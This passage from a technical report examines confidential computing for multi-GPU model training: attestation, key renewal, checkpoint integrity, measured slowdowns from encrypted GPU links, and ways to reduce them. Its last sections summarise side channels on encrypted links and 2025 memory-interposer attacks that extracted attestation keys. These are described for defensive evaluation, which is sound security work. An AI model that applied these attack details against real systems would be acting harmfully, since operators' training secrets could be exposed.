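
Having a key service check each server is simpler than having all the servers verify one another, since 128 servers form 8,128 pairs. The service checks each server and signs a short-lived certificate for its virtual machine's public key. The virtual machines then accept connections only from others with a certificate for the same run. Otherwise, a genuine, fully attested machine belonging to another customer could join.

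*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Manifold Labs, a computing marketplace, verifies servers that belong to anonymous owners. Each owner receives a virtual machine image encrypted under its own key. A small program in the image runs early in start-up, sends the CPU's report to a key service, and gets the disk key only if the report's measurements match the expected values.

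After that, each server has to prove its state again about every 72 minutes. Each time, the virtual machine puts its GPUs' report and the verifier's nonce into the CPU report, which binds the two reports together.

Repeated checks can detect that a server has restarted with different software or that a GPU has left confidential mode. They are less likely to detect a break-in to a running program, because the measurements mostly cover how the machine started. A change that the next check would detect could still go unnoticed for up to 72 minutes, or more than 2,000 training steps at two seconds each.

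The key service also ties each virtual machine to the internet address from which it first connected. Patidar and colleagues say that this makes it much harder to copy the encrypted disk to another computer. But an owner can put a different server behind the same address, because an address identifies a place on the network rather than a piece of hardware.

Their design has a larger weakness for multi-GPU training. It starts the GPUs in Protected PCIe mode, which leaves NVLink traffic readable, even though the server is on the untrusted owner's premises.

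Clusters also introduce another insider, the Kubernetes administrator, who can normally open a command line inside a running container. According to *EnclaveX*, this also works in a confidential virtual machine and gives the administrator control from the inside. The EnclaveX design therefore attests the training program as well as the machine. A module in the virtual machine's kernel measures the program, and a separate service releases the keys only to that program. The kernel also blocks memory dumps, which would otherwise reveal the keys.

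The researchers found no measurable slowdown compared with an ordinary confidential virtual machine, but they tested only an already trained model on one H200. For software that trains a model across several organisations, NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI* takes the simpler approach of disabling logins, blocking remote access and restricting network ports. This is easier to check, but it prevents the developer's own engineers from logging in to fix a stalled run.

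### Replacing servers and renewing keys

The more servers a run uses, the more often one of them fails. An ordinary cluster can start a spare and reload the latest checkpoint. In a confidential cluster, the spare must first pass attestation, then get a certificate and the checkpoint keys from the key service. IBM Research's *Confidential Computing for Scaling Inference Workloads*, a talk about serving trained models on several machines, says that adding servers with correct attestation and moving encrypted data to them take considerable administrative work and reduce performance.

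Developers can save time by starting spare servers before they are needed, but should attest them again when they join the run. When a server fails, developers should also revoke its certificate and change any network keys it shared with the others. Otherwise, someone who later got into that server could still read the run's traffic.

Network software can usually renew its keys without stopping. The keys between a virtual machine and its GPUs are harder to change. In Protected PCIe mode, changing them requires restarting the virtual machine. Because all the servers exchange gradients in every step, restarting one stops the whole run, so it makes sense to restart them all together.

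Training across servers also makes these restarts more frequent, because it uses up the AES-GCM message numbers faster. When a run stays in one server, this link regularly carries only a small amount of text and commands. With two servers and data parallelism, each GPU would also send 10.25 GB of gradients over the link per step. If the messages are about 517 KB, as in the B200 measurements, the gradients take roughly 20,000 messages per step in each direction, while the GPU's share of the training text takes about two.

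NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes give a second reason to renew keys. An attacker with high-level access to the server could record ciphertext over a long period and try to break the encryption or recover the key. Sending more data under one key gives such an attacker more material to work with.

### Protecting checkpoints and shared storage

Large runs keep their training data and checkpoints in storage that all the servers can reach. The provider usually operates this storage, so the virtual machines have to encrypt every file before it leaves private memory. The host link is fast enough to move the checkpoints. A full checkpoint of the 41-billion-weight model is 492 GB, or 61.5 GB from each GPU in one server. Each GPU's share takes about six seconds to transfer at 10 GB per second.

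The keys should belong to the training run, not to a particular machine. In the Manifold Labs system, each virtual machine has its own disk key and becomes permanently inaccessible if its IP address changes. That is acceptable for a rented machine with nothing irreplaceable on it, but a checkpoint stored only on that disk would be lost.

Using many servers also gives the host more ways to tamper with a restart. Each server usually saves its own slice of the checkpoint. After a failure, the host could return the slice from step 1,000 to one server and the slice from step 900 to another. Both slices would pass their tag checks, but together they would form a model that never existed during training. To prevent this, the developer can have the run sign a list containing the step number and a fingerprint of every slice, and keep the latest list in the trusted record of checkpoints.

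Phala's product page *Private Training* describes a way to tie stored data to a particular training program. Each data owner encrypts their files with a key derived from several values, including a fingerprint of the approved training software and its settings. If anyone changes the software, it derives a different key and can't decrypt the files. After the run, the system signs a record of the code, data, settings and finished model.

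This is strong protection against an unauthorised program, but awkward for a long training run. If the same rule covered checkpoints and a developer fixed a bug halfway through, the corrected program couldn't open the checkpoints the old one had saved. The developer would need an approved way to re-encrypt them for the new version.

### Documented runs

Nobody has publicly documented a frontier-scale confidential training run, or even a smaller one that reports its speed while GPUs in several servers exchange gradients at every step. The closest published examples with a named model and hardware all fit in one server:

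| Source | Model | Hardware | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential.ai researchers | 41 billion weights | 8 B200s | 15.8 s per step |
| Confidential.ai researchers | Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | 8 B200s | 2.4 s per step |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 8 B300s | Only relative to the same run without protection |
| Phala | Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights in 4-bit form | 4 H200s | None |

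Phala advertises training with encrypted gradients "across attested H200 nodes" (servers). But its page lists no job that uses more than four GPUs and gives no speed figures, so it is weak evidence that the feature works at scale.

Verma and Drean also mention measuring the overhead of confidential mode on Hopper GPUs while Workshop Labs, an AI company, fine-tuned Kimi K2 Thinking, a much larger model. In a forum post about the company's training software for that model, addiefoote8 reported 6,660 tokens per second on a single server with eight H200s, but did not say whether confidential mode was on.

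NVIDIA's FLARE connects confidential virtual machines in different places, but it uses federated learning, in which participants synchronize less often than in ordinary training. Each participant trains on its own data for a while, then sends an update to a central server, which combines the updates and returns a new model. A developer could likewise reduce traffic over the slow host link by exchanging updates less often. If two servers exchanged 10.25 GB per GPU every 100 steps instead of every step, the average would fall to about 0.1 GB per GPU per step. The copies of the model would diverge between exchanges, so the developer would have to test whether the finished model was as good as one from ordinary training.

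## Estimating and reducing the slowdown of training

Before renting machines for weeks, a developer needs to know how much longer the run will take with protection on. Protection hardly slows the arithmetic. Yin and Wang multiplied large matrices on a B300 at 1,574 trillion operations per second with confidential mode off and 1,570 trillion with it on. The added time comes from the links, where data moves more slowly and each transfer or command has a fixed delay.

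These costs matter only when a GPU has to wait for them. Engineers call communication "exposed" when the GPUs have no computation to do in the meantime. This gives a rough formula for one training step:

confidential step time = T + C(r − 1) + N × d

T is the normal step time, and C is the part of T that the GPUs spend on exposed communication. r is the ratio of a transfer's time in confidential mode to its normal time. N is the number of exposed transfers and commands, and d is the extra delay for each one. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, by Yang, Sonji and Jog, gives a more detailed model for a single GPU, with separate terms for copies, program launches, calculation and memory allocation.

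### Counting the encryptions in an all-reduce

A ring all-reduce among *n* GPUs takes 2(*n* − 1) steps. In each step, every GPU encrypts the chunk it sends and decrypts the chunk it receives. Each GPU therefore performs 4(*n* − 1) cryptographic operations per all-reduce, where encryption includes computing the authentication tag and decryption includes checking it.

Training software collects gradients in buckets and starts an all-reduce whenever a bucket is full. With *n* GPUs and *k* all-reduces per training step, each GPU performs 4*k*(*n* − 1) operations per step. Lee and colleagues counted 142 all-reduces per step for GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI language model with about 1.5 billion weights. With four GPUs, each GPU therefore performs 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations per step.

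| Model | All-reduces per step | Operations with 2 GPUs | With 4 GPUs | With 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images) | 5 | 20 | 60 | 140 |
| BERT-Large (text) | 38 | 152 | 456 | 1,064 |
| GPT-2 XL (text) | 142 | 568 | 1,704 | 3,976 |

Adding GPUs increases the number of operations faster than the amount of data each GPU sends. Going from two GPUs to four triples the operations but halves the chunk size, so each GPU sends only 1.5 times as many bytes. If the measured overhead also triples, most of it must come from a fixed delay per operation.

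### An emulation on up to eight GPUs

When Lee and colleagues did their study, NVIDIA had not released a driver that supported several GPUs with encrypted links in one confidential virtual machine. They therefore wrote their own GPU programs to encrypt, decrypt and check the gradients during ordinary data-parallel training in PyTorch. AES-GCM tags are normally computed serially, which suits a GPU badly, so they split each message into as many as 65,536 pieces and computed the tags in parallel.

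Training times under emulation differed from those on a real H100 in confidential mode by 1.3 percent on average for the language models, and by 13 and 16 percent for the two image models. This check used a single GPU, so it tested the link to the CPU but not the links between GPUs, which were the subject of the study.

The table shows the ratio of training step time with the emulated encryption to step time without it. A dash means that Lee and colleagues did not state the figure.

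| Model | 2 GPUs | 4 GPUs | 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.97 | 3.29 | – |
| GPT-2 Large | 16.8 | 42.4 | – |
| GPT-2 XL | – | 41.6 | 81.8 |
| Average of six models | – | 8.68 | 16 |

The four-GPU average is probably a geometric mean, which gives extreme values less weight. It can't be an ordinary mean, because the two GPT-2 models alone would raise that to 14.

Unprotected steps took about 1.2 times as long on four GPUs as on two. After adjusting for this, the time that encryption added grew by a factor of 3.1 for GPT-2 Large and 2.8 for ResNet-50. These are close to the factor of 3 expected from the number of operations and well above the 1.5 expected from the number of bytes.

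Fewer, larger transfers should then reduce the slowdown, and Lee and colleagues tested this by changing PyTorch's bucket size for GPT-2 XL. The last column multiplies the number of transfers by the relative overhead of each.

| Size of each transfer | Transfers per step | Relative cost of each | Relative total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 MB (default) | 145 | 1.00 | 145 |
| 123 MB | 49 | 1.08 | 53 |
| 246 MB | 26 | 1.24 | 32 |
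| 430 MB | 9 | 1.60 | 14 |
| 861 MB | 8 | 2.69 | 22 |

Nearly tripling the size of a transfer raised its overhead by only 8 percent. Total overhead was lowest with 430 MB transfers, where it fell by 90 percent. This figure is a little doubtful because the nine transfers of 430 MB total 3.9 GB, while the transfers in the other rows total 6 to 7 GB. However, the measured training times were also shortest at this size.

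With these larger buckets, Lee and colleagues report a remaining slowdown of 1.62 times on two GPUs and 3.03 times on four. The four-GPU figure doesn't quite agree with their report that the change made training 7.31 times as fast, which would reduce the slowdown from 41.6 times to 5.7. By either figure, the larger buckets removed most of the slowdown.

Fully sharded training of the same model on two GPUs took only 21 percent longer with encryption. The lower number of exchanges is a better explanation for this than their smaller size, which Lee and colleagues cite, because sharded training normally sends more data in total than plain data parallelism. In each step, their sharded run used five collective operations with a single round of sending each, so each GPU performed 10 cryptographic operations instead of 568.

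In a test with four GPUs, training took 1.81 times as long with a tree-shaped all-reduce as with a ring. GPUs in the middle of the tree have to decrypt data from two others and encrypt the sum for a third while the rest wait. With so few GPUs, a tree probably saves too few steps to make up for this.

### Paired runs on eight B200s

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (June 2026) reports on training runs that used NVIDIA's own NVLink encryption. The researchers work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in favorable results. Their comparison is easy to check, though, because they ran each job twice on the same server, with the same GPUs and disks, and changed only the GPUs' confidential mode and the type of virtual machine.

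| Model and number format | Division of the model | Normal step | Confidential step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit | Tensor parallelism | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion weights, 8-bit | Tensor parallelism | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights, 16-bit or 8-bit not specified | Expert parallelism | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The paper's summary gives the training slowdown as 10 to 13 percent, but that range leaves out the 8-bit run. For a 30-day run on eight B200s at Verda's prices, a 13 percent slowdown adds about four days and $7,100.

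The same researchers measured NVLink directly on four B200s. In an all-to-all, every GPU sends different data to every other GPU, as in expert parallelism.

| Test | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads by the copy engines | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12.0% |
| Writes by the copy engines | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | −10.9% |
| Reads by the arithmetic units | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18% |
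| Writes by the arithmetic units | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
| Delay of a small write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | About 4 times as long |

The first four rows seem to add up the traffic between all pairs of GPUs, since a single B200 can send at most 900 GB per second. The paper reports a 10 percent loss for both the all-reduce and the all-to-all, but its own speeds give the larger losses shown here, which affects the estimate below.

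### Why the two studies differ so much

Most of the gap comes from the difference in encryption speed. ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, so its gradients take up 102 MB at four bytes each. With two GPUs, each GPU had to encrypt 102 MB and decrypt another 102 MB in every step. Lee and colleagues report that a step grew from about 200 ms to 394 ms, with less than 40 percent of the longer step spent on protection. Their programs therefore processed roughly 1.3 GB per second, whereas the dedicated circuits in B200 links encrypt hundreds of gigabytes per second.

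The emulated encryption also ran on the arithmetic units used for training, so the GPU could not do both at full speed. Dedicated encryption circuits leave those units free for training.

The workloads also differed. GPT-2 XL left so little free memory that each GPU processed only one text example per step. Each step therefore involved very little computation relative to the 6 GB of gradients, and in the two-GPU runs encryption took more than 93 percent of the time for both GPT-2 models. The B200 runs did far more computation per step. Assuming six operations per weight per token, the reported speed of 627 trillion operations per second on each GPU corresponds to about 280,000 tokens per step.

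The slowdowns that Lee and colleagues reported are therefore a poor guide to slowdowns on Blackwell. Verma and Drean measured a fixed delay of 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on B300s. With that delay, GPT-2 XL's 142 all-reduces would add about 2 ms per step. Counting operations is still useful wherever software does the encryption, as it does between confidential servers.

### Does lost bandwidth explain the 13 percent?

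The Confidential.ai researchers attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypted communication. This can be checked with the formula above: if lost bandwidth is the only cause, the extra time equals the exposed share of the step multiplied by (r − 1). For the all-reduce, r is 185/156, or 1.186. A 13.3 percent slowdown then requires exposed communication to take up 13.3/18.6, or about 71 percent, of the normal step.

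The answer depends heavily on which bandwidth loss applies:

| Measured loss | Extra time per transfer | Share needed, 16-bit run | Share needed, 8-bit run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as printed for the all-reduce | 11% | 119% | 217% |
| 11–12%, copy engines | 12–14% | 97–108% | 177–197% |
| 16%, from the all-reduce speeds | 19% | 71% | 130% |
| 18%, arithmetic units | 22% | 59–60% | 108–110% |

A share can't exceed 100 percent, so the printed loss of 10 percent can't account for the 16-bit result, and none of the measured losses can account for the 8-bit one.

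Whether 60 or 71 percent is realistic depends on how long the arithmetic takes. If a B200 multiplies matrices about as fast as the B300 that Yin and Wang tested, the arithmetic in a 13.95-second step takes about 5.6 seconds, which leaves 60 percent of the step for communication and everything else.

We can also estimate the traffic from the model's shape. With the 50 layers and 8,192 numbers per token assumed earlier in this report, tensor parallelism makes each GPU send about 1,630 GB for 280,000 tokens. This takes 8.8 seconds at 185 GB per second and 10.4 seconds at 156 GB per second. Adding 5.6 seconds of arithmetic to the 8.8 gives 14.4 seconds, close to the measured 13.95. The slower rate is predicted to add 1.6 seconds, which is also close to the measured increase of 1.85.

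Fixed delays could account for the rest of the slowdown. If the software processes 4,096 tokens at a time, it performs about 13,800 all-reduces per step, and a delay of 10 to 15 microseconds on each adds 0.14 to 0.21 seconds. The estimate matches the slowdown more closely than the assumptions justify, because the real model may have a different shape and the bandwidth test used four GPUs instead of eight. Still, lost bandwidth could plausibly explain most of the 16-bit slowdown if the GPUs can overlap almost none of their communication with computation. This is a reasonable assumption for tensor parallelism, because each layer has to wait for the previous all-reduce.

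The slowdown in the 8-bit run is harder to explain. Confidential mode added 3.5 seconds to each step, but unchanged traffic should add only about 1.8 seconds, including the fixed delays. The researchers say communication takes up a larger share of the 8-bit step because the step is shorter while the traffic between GPUs stays the same size. But without confidential mode, their 8-bit step took 14.5 seconds, longer than the 13.95 seconds for the 16-bit step.

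Extra commands may account for the remaining 1.7 seconds. Training with 8-bit numbers needs additional small GPU programs to scale values into the narrow range that 8 bits can represent. At the 31 microseconds per command measured with eight GPUs, 1.7 seconds allows about 55,000 commands, or 16 per layer for each portion of 4,096 tokens. This explanation requires that the GPUs had to wait for those commands, and nobody has published a trace that could confirm it.

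Slower memory access could also contribute to the slowdown in either run. Yin and Wang found that a B300 read and wrote its own memory about 9 percent more slowly in confidential mode, although the Confidential.ai researchers report no effect on memory. If a quarter of a step's time depends on memory speed, this would lengthen the step by 2.4 percent.

The other is the loss of multicast, which also prevents the switches from adding up gradients. In a ring all-reduce across eight GPUs, each GPU sends 1.75 times the size of the data, but if the switches do the adding, each GPU sends the data roughly once. An unprotected run that used the switches would therefore have a large advantage. The four-GPU test suggests that this was not a major factor, because losing addition in the switches should have slowed the all-reduce by much more than 16 percent.

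### Fine-tuning on H200s and B300s

Verma and Drean measured larger slowdowns. They work for Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in enclaves for its customers, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate them. They fine-tuned two models with NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel software, either by updating all the weights or with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

| Model | GPUs | Method | Throughput lost | Extra time |
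|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 8 H200s | All weights | 18.0% | 22% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 8 H200s | LoRA | 32.3% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 8 B300s | All weights | 21.0% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 8 B300s | LoRA | 29.7% | 42% |

LoRA training slows down more because LoRA reduces the arithmetic in each step but not the number of commands and exchanges, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of the step.

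The H200 results are the most informative because Hopper's multi-GPU mode doesn't encrypt NVLink. Training still lost 18 to 32 percent of its speed, so encryption between the GPUs can't be the only cause of the slowdown. In separate tests, small exchanges between H200s took 9 to 13 microseconds longer in confidential mode, almost the same increase as on B300s. Verma and Drean infer that the delay comes from NVIDIA's firmware setting up each exchange, but they couldn't confirm this because the firmware is closed.

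Each configuration ran once per mode, and its speed was taken as the median over 80 to 100 steps after a warm-up. The batch sizes and the way the models were divided aren't stated, so the results are hard to compare with the B200 runs. The Llama recipes use SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about short passages. Short examples may have given the GPUs less to compute between commands.

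Yang and colleagues saw the same effect on a single H100, where NVLink isn't used. When they trained six image-recognition models, confidential mode reduced throughput by an average of 24 percent with 64 images per batch and 7.3 percent with 1,024.

For planning, 11 to 13 percent extra time is a reasonable estimate for a well-tuned 16-bit run with large steps on eight B200s. Fine-tuning with standard recipes could take 20 to 50 percent longer.

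Published figures for inference are a poor guide to the slowdown of training. NVIDIA advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance on a B300 server, and its tests found throughput losses of 1.0 to 7.5 percent, but those tests covered only inference. Training resembles the first stage of inference, when the model processes a whole prompt at once and the GPUs exchange large amounts of data. In the Confidential.ai tests, throughput fell by 14.4 percent when a model read 1,024 tokens and wrote 256, but by only 1.1 percent when it wrote 2,048 and so spent most of its time generating tokens one by one.

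### Choosing how to divide the model

The most effective change is to reduce the traffic that GPUs have to wait for. For the 41-billion-weight model with 280,000 tokens per step, tensor parallelism sends about 1,630 GB from each GPU, while fully sharded training sends 215 GB if each GPU processes its share of the batch in one pass. At the all-reduce speeds above, the lost bandwidth would add about 0.2 seconds to a 14-second step, or 1.6 percent, with fully sharded training, even if none of the traffic overlapped with computation. Fully sharded training also lets the software collect the next layer's weights while the GPU works on the current layer, which tensor parallelism doesn't allow.

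This advantage depends on having enough memory for activations. The model's weights, gradients and optimizer data take up 82 GB on each of eight GPUs. A B200 has about 183 GB of usable memory, and confidential mode reserves 0.7 GB for the driver. If activations don't fit in the rest, the software has to process the batch in several portions, and it may collect all the weights again for each one. With nine portions of about 4,000 tokens per GPU, sharded training would send roughly 1,400 to 1,900 GB, about as much as tensor parallelism. Recomputing activations in the backward pass saves memory and may be worth the extra arithmetic, since confidential mode barely slows arithmetic.

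Nobody has published a paired test of these options for training, but the Confidential.ai inference tests suggest the same conclusion. In one model, pairs of GPUs shared the attention layers through tensor parallelism, and the performance loss grew from 9.0 to 14.5 percent as prompts grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. In another model, which didn't split those layers, the loss fell from 11.1 to 1.9 percent. The models and the number of GPUs differed, so only the trends are comparable.

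When a model needs tensor parallelism, a smaller group is usually better. In a separate inference test, four GPUs lost 1.5 percent and eight lost about 3 percent, and four produced 94 percent as much total output as eight. A training run could use two groups of four, each with its own copy of the model, if memory allows. In that arrangement, the 41-billion-weight model needs 164 GB per GPU, which leaves little room for activations on a B200 but more on a B300.

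Pipeline parallelism should also do well because it sends relatively little data, although the Confidential.ai researchers did not test it. Expert parallelism avoids the large all-reduces inside expert layers but sends many small messages, so the fourfold delay for small writes affects it more. The slowdown with expert parallelism was still 11 percent in the B200 training test.

### Batch size, buckets and number formats

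A larger batch reduces the share of training time spent exchanging gradients, both within and between servers. With tensor parallelism, it reduces the share spent on fixed delays but not the share lost to lower bandwidth, because the traffic grows with the batch. Changing the batch size can also change what the model learns, so the developer has to check the model's quality as well as the training speed.

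Bucket size matters much less on Blackwell than in Lee and colleagues' emulation. With plain data parallelism, sending 82 GB of gradients in 44 MB buckets takes about 1,860 all-reduces, and a 12.5-microsecond delay on each adds 23 ms in total. Buckets of 400 MB would reduce this to about 3 ms. Saving about 20 ms is negligible in a 14-second step but could be worthwhile in a fine-tuning step of a few hundred milliseconds, as long as the larger buckets don't delay the start of communication too much.

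A smaller number format reduces the slowdown from encryption only if it reduces the amount of data sent over the links. The B200 run used 8-bit numbers for calculation but did not reduce the traffic between GPUs. With confidential mode on, it was 14 percent slower than the 16-bit run, so 16-bit numbers are the safer starting point.

Yang and colleagues found a similar problem with automatic mixed precision, in which software switches between 32-bit and 16-bit numbers during training. The conversions add work, and at a batch size of 64, mixed precision reduced the throughput of confidential training by an average of 19.7 percent. It became worthwhile at a batch size of 1,024.

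### Keeping data on the GPU

Some training software saves GPU memory by keeping the optimizer's data in main memory. If each of eight GPUs had to fetch and return 61.5 GB in every step, the transfers would take about 10.6 seconds in confidential mode at the speeds measured on a B300, compared with 2.2 seconds normally. Adding GPUs or choosing ones with more memory may cost less than the extra training time.

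Unified memory, which transfers pages automatically, slows programs even more. Yang and colleagues found that it made GPU programs take 5.3 times as long on average without confidential mode and 189 times as long with it. They also found that confidential mode made allocating GPU memory take 5.7 times as long and freeing it 10.5 times as long, so programs should reuse memory instead of releasing it after every step.

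Small reads from the GPU can also slow training. Many training programs print the model's error after each step, which makes the CPU wait for the GPU to send it. In confidential mode, the CPU also waits for copies meant to run in the background. Reading the error every 50 or 100 steps, or from a separate thread, avoids most of these pauses. For inference, moving such reads to a separate thread, together with other software fixes, cut a single B200's performance loss from 34–39 percent to under 1 percent.

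Merging small GPU programs also reduces the number of commands, but merging as many as possible isn't always fastest. Yang and colleagues found that the first launch of a new program takes far longer than later ones, and that their fully merged test ran slower than one with a moderate number of launches.

### Measuring the slowdown

Confidential mode interferes with several tools that engineers normally use to find delays. On drivers with the faulty CUDA timers, autotuners (programs that time several versions of a calculation and keep the fastest) may pick a slow version. NVIDIA's fix for one widely used library reads the GPU's global timer instead. The computer's ordinary clock is enough to time a whole training run.

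In confidential mode, NVIDIA's profiler still records CPU activity but does not trace GPU programs. A debugging mode restores some of this detail and slows the GPU down, so its results can show where time goes but not how fast the protected run will be. It is easier to profile the job first with confidential mode off, using non-sensitive data. The developer can then put the measured exposed communication time and number of exchanges into the formula.

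Earlier programs can also distort a test by leaving the GPU in a faulty state. The Confidential.ai researchers found that GPUs in this state reported 100 percent utilisation but worked more slowly and drew more power. One early test showed a 16 percent performance loss for a job whose true loss was 2 percent. The researchers now restart the machine before every measurement.

Power readings help distinguish this fault from real overhead. A GPU waiting for data draws less power than usual, as the B200s did during confidential training. Utilisation is less helpful, because it was the same in both modes even though the confidential steps took 13 percent longer.

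A fair comparison could follow these steps:

1. Use the same server, GPUs, disks, software versions and training data for both modes.
2. Restart the machine before each run, and confirm which mode is on.
3. Discard the first steps, which include slow first launches and memory allocation.
4. Time at least 80 to 100 steps with an ordinary clock and take the median.
5. Repeat each mode several times. Single inference runs in the Confidential.ai tests varied by about two percentage points, enough to hide the effect of a small adjustment.

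The unprotected run should use its fastest settings, even if confidential mode doesn't support them. NVIDIA's inference baseline left out an option for sharing memory between GPUs. If that option would have made the unprotected system faster, the published comparison understates how much protection slows the system.

Comparing results also requires consistent units, because the same slowdown looks smaller as a throughput loss than as extra training time. A fractional throughput loss *L* lengthens a run by *L*/(1 − *L*), so a 32.3 percent loss makes the run 48 percent longer.

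Developers can misidentify the cause of a slowdown even with a detailed profile. Yin and Wang attributed almost all of one inference slowdown to small copies that reserved new memory each time and took 44 times as long in confidential mode. Changing the program to reuse memory did not make it faster, but changing the order in which the software scheduled its work recovered 57 percent of the loss. Developers should therefore change one setting at a time and measure whole training steps before adopting the change for a long run.

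## Testing for leaks and attacks that link encryption does not stop

The short runs that measure the slowdown can also show what still leaks. Link encryption hides the contents of messages, but some attacks need only the messages' size and timing. Others target the processor, the GPUs or the training program, where the data is readable.

### Traffic patterns on encrypted links

An observer can infer the model's shape from the size of encrypted messages. Suppose the 41-billion-weight model trains on eight GPUs with tensor parallelism, 4,096 tokens at a time. A standard language model has roughly 12 × layers × width² weights, where width is how many numbers represent each token.

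| What the observer sees or already knows | Calculation | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A 492 GB checkpoint going to storage | 492 GB ÷ 12 bytes | 41 billion weights |
| 200 equal all-reduces for each portion | 200 ÷ 4 per layer | 50 layers |
| The number of weights and layers | √(41 billion ÷ (12 × 50)) | A width of about 8,270, so probably 8,192 |
| 117.4 MB from each GPU per all-reduce | 117.4 MB ÷ 1.75 ÷ 2 bytes ÷ 8,192 | About 4,090 tokens, so probably 4,096 |

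The host can measure the checkpoint on its own, but counting the all-reduces requires a tap on NVLink or some control over the switches. A competitor would learn the architecture and batch size from these measurements, but no weights or text. Expert parallelism can also leak some information about the text if the software doesn't pad its messages.

Few studies have tested for such leaks with confidential mode on. Gu and colleagues did so on one H100 and could tell large transfers from small ones on one minor path. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that nobody has systematically studied side channels inside enclaves that are specific to transformers, the usual design for language models.

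*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that used one GPU to spy on another in the same server, on a system without confidential mode. The attacker, an ordinary tenant, repeatedly timed reads of its own buffer in main memory. These reads took longer when the victim's GPU wrote to main memory, because both were competing for the same memory controller.

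The delay depended mainly on how many different memory pages the victim used. At 4 GB per second, a victim that spread its writes over many pages slowed the attacker's reads by about 80 nanoseconds, while one that reused a small area had little effect. The delay levelled off once the writes covered around 24 MiB.

Song and colleagues used this signal to estimate the length of a language model's answers, and their estimates put the answers in almost perfect order of length (a correlation of 0.99). If the model's refusals were shorter than its other answers, the researchers could also tell whether it had refused a request, with up to 95.5 percent accuracy. The complete attack failed on about a third of new victim processes and against a production system that wrote to main memory in short bursts.

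Training usually writes little to main memory between checkpoints. A run that keeps its optimizer data there writes much more, and could reveal the timing of its steps to a neighbour. Confidential mode may weaken the signal, because transfers pass through staging buffers of about 517 KB each. If the driver reuses fewer than about 50 of them, the transfers stay below the 24 MiB level. This remains a guess, because Song and colleagues tested separate processes, containers and user accounts rather than confidential virtual machines.

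PCIe congestion can leak information in a similar way. *USBSnoop* (2025) describes an earlier attack called Invisible Probe, in which a network card shared PCIe lanes with a GPU. By timing delays in the card's traffic, the attackers inferred the architecture of the model on the GPU. Encryption would not prevent this, because encrypted traffic causes congestion too. Song and colleagues report that other researchers have used contention on the links between GPUs in attacks, but whether those attacks work against encrypted NVLink is an open question.

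*PAGE404* (2026) describes another attack, which is less relevant here. An attacker in one partition of a Grace Hopper GPU can use a counter shared by all the partitions to identify language models running in the others and measure the length of their inputs and outputs. NVIDIA's validated confidential set-ups don't divide a GPU between customers, so a training run in one of them would not be exposed to another customer in a neighbouring partition.

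Renting the whole server removes other tenants but not the host. If tenants share a server, the provider can give them separate memory controllers. In tests by Song and colleagues, this reduced the victim's effect on the attacker's read times from hundreds of nanoseconds to less than one.

The software can limit what the host learns by using fixed batch sizes and padding messages between experts to a fixed length. Reserving room for 25 percent more tokens than the average expert receives increases traffic between experts by 25 percent.

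A developer can test for these leaks on a server it controls by running the job several times with different secrets, such as two datasets or two model shapes, and recording only what the host could see. If a simple classifier can tell the recordings apart, an attacker can too. If it can't, there may still be a leak that a better classifier would find.

### Physical attacks on server memory

A break in the CPU enclave exposes everything sent to the GPUs. In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on enclaves. Each uses an interposer, a small device connected to the wires between the processor and a memory module.

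| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | What the interposer does | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirects memory addresses | Read and write access to memory that SGX protects |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted data | The key that signs SGX attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted data | An Intel key that makes it possible to forge SGX and TDX reports, and signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

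The costs come from KU Leuven, whose researchers built Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham; SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*; and Chuang and colleagues, who developed TEE.fail. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

TEE.fail matters most for GPU training because it works on current servers with DDR5 memory. It exploits the repeated ciphertexts described at the start of this report. Chuang and colleagues matched these ciphertexts while the processor signed a report, and recovered Intel's key from a single signature.

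The researchers attacked a machine whose status was fully up to date, so a key service that rejects outdated processors would still have accepted it. They used the relayed GPU evidence described earlier to run two applications without protection, a notebook service for programmers and an interface to a language model.

An attacker therefore doesn't need to touch the server that a developer plans to rent, because a key taken from another machine is enough.

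Attackers could also try to steal the secrets of a particular training run. Chuang and colleagues extracted an application's private key directly from a running enclave, without attacking Intel's attestation. The obvious targets in training would be the checkpoint keys and the keys shared with the GPUs, though the researchers did not test either.

Copying the weights from main memory this way would be much harder. The interposer captures traffic on one memory channel, while a TDX server with DDR5 has at least 16. The method also depends on recognising repeated values. AES encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, each holding eight two-byte weights, and the same eight weights will rarely appear twice at the same address.

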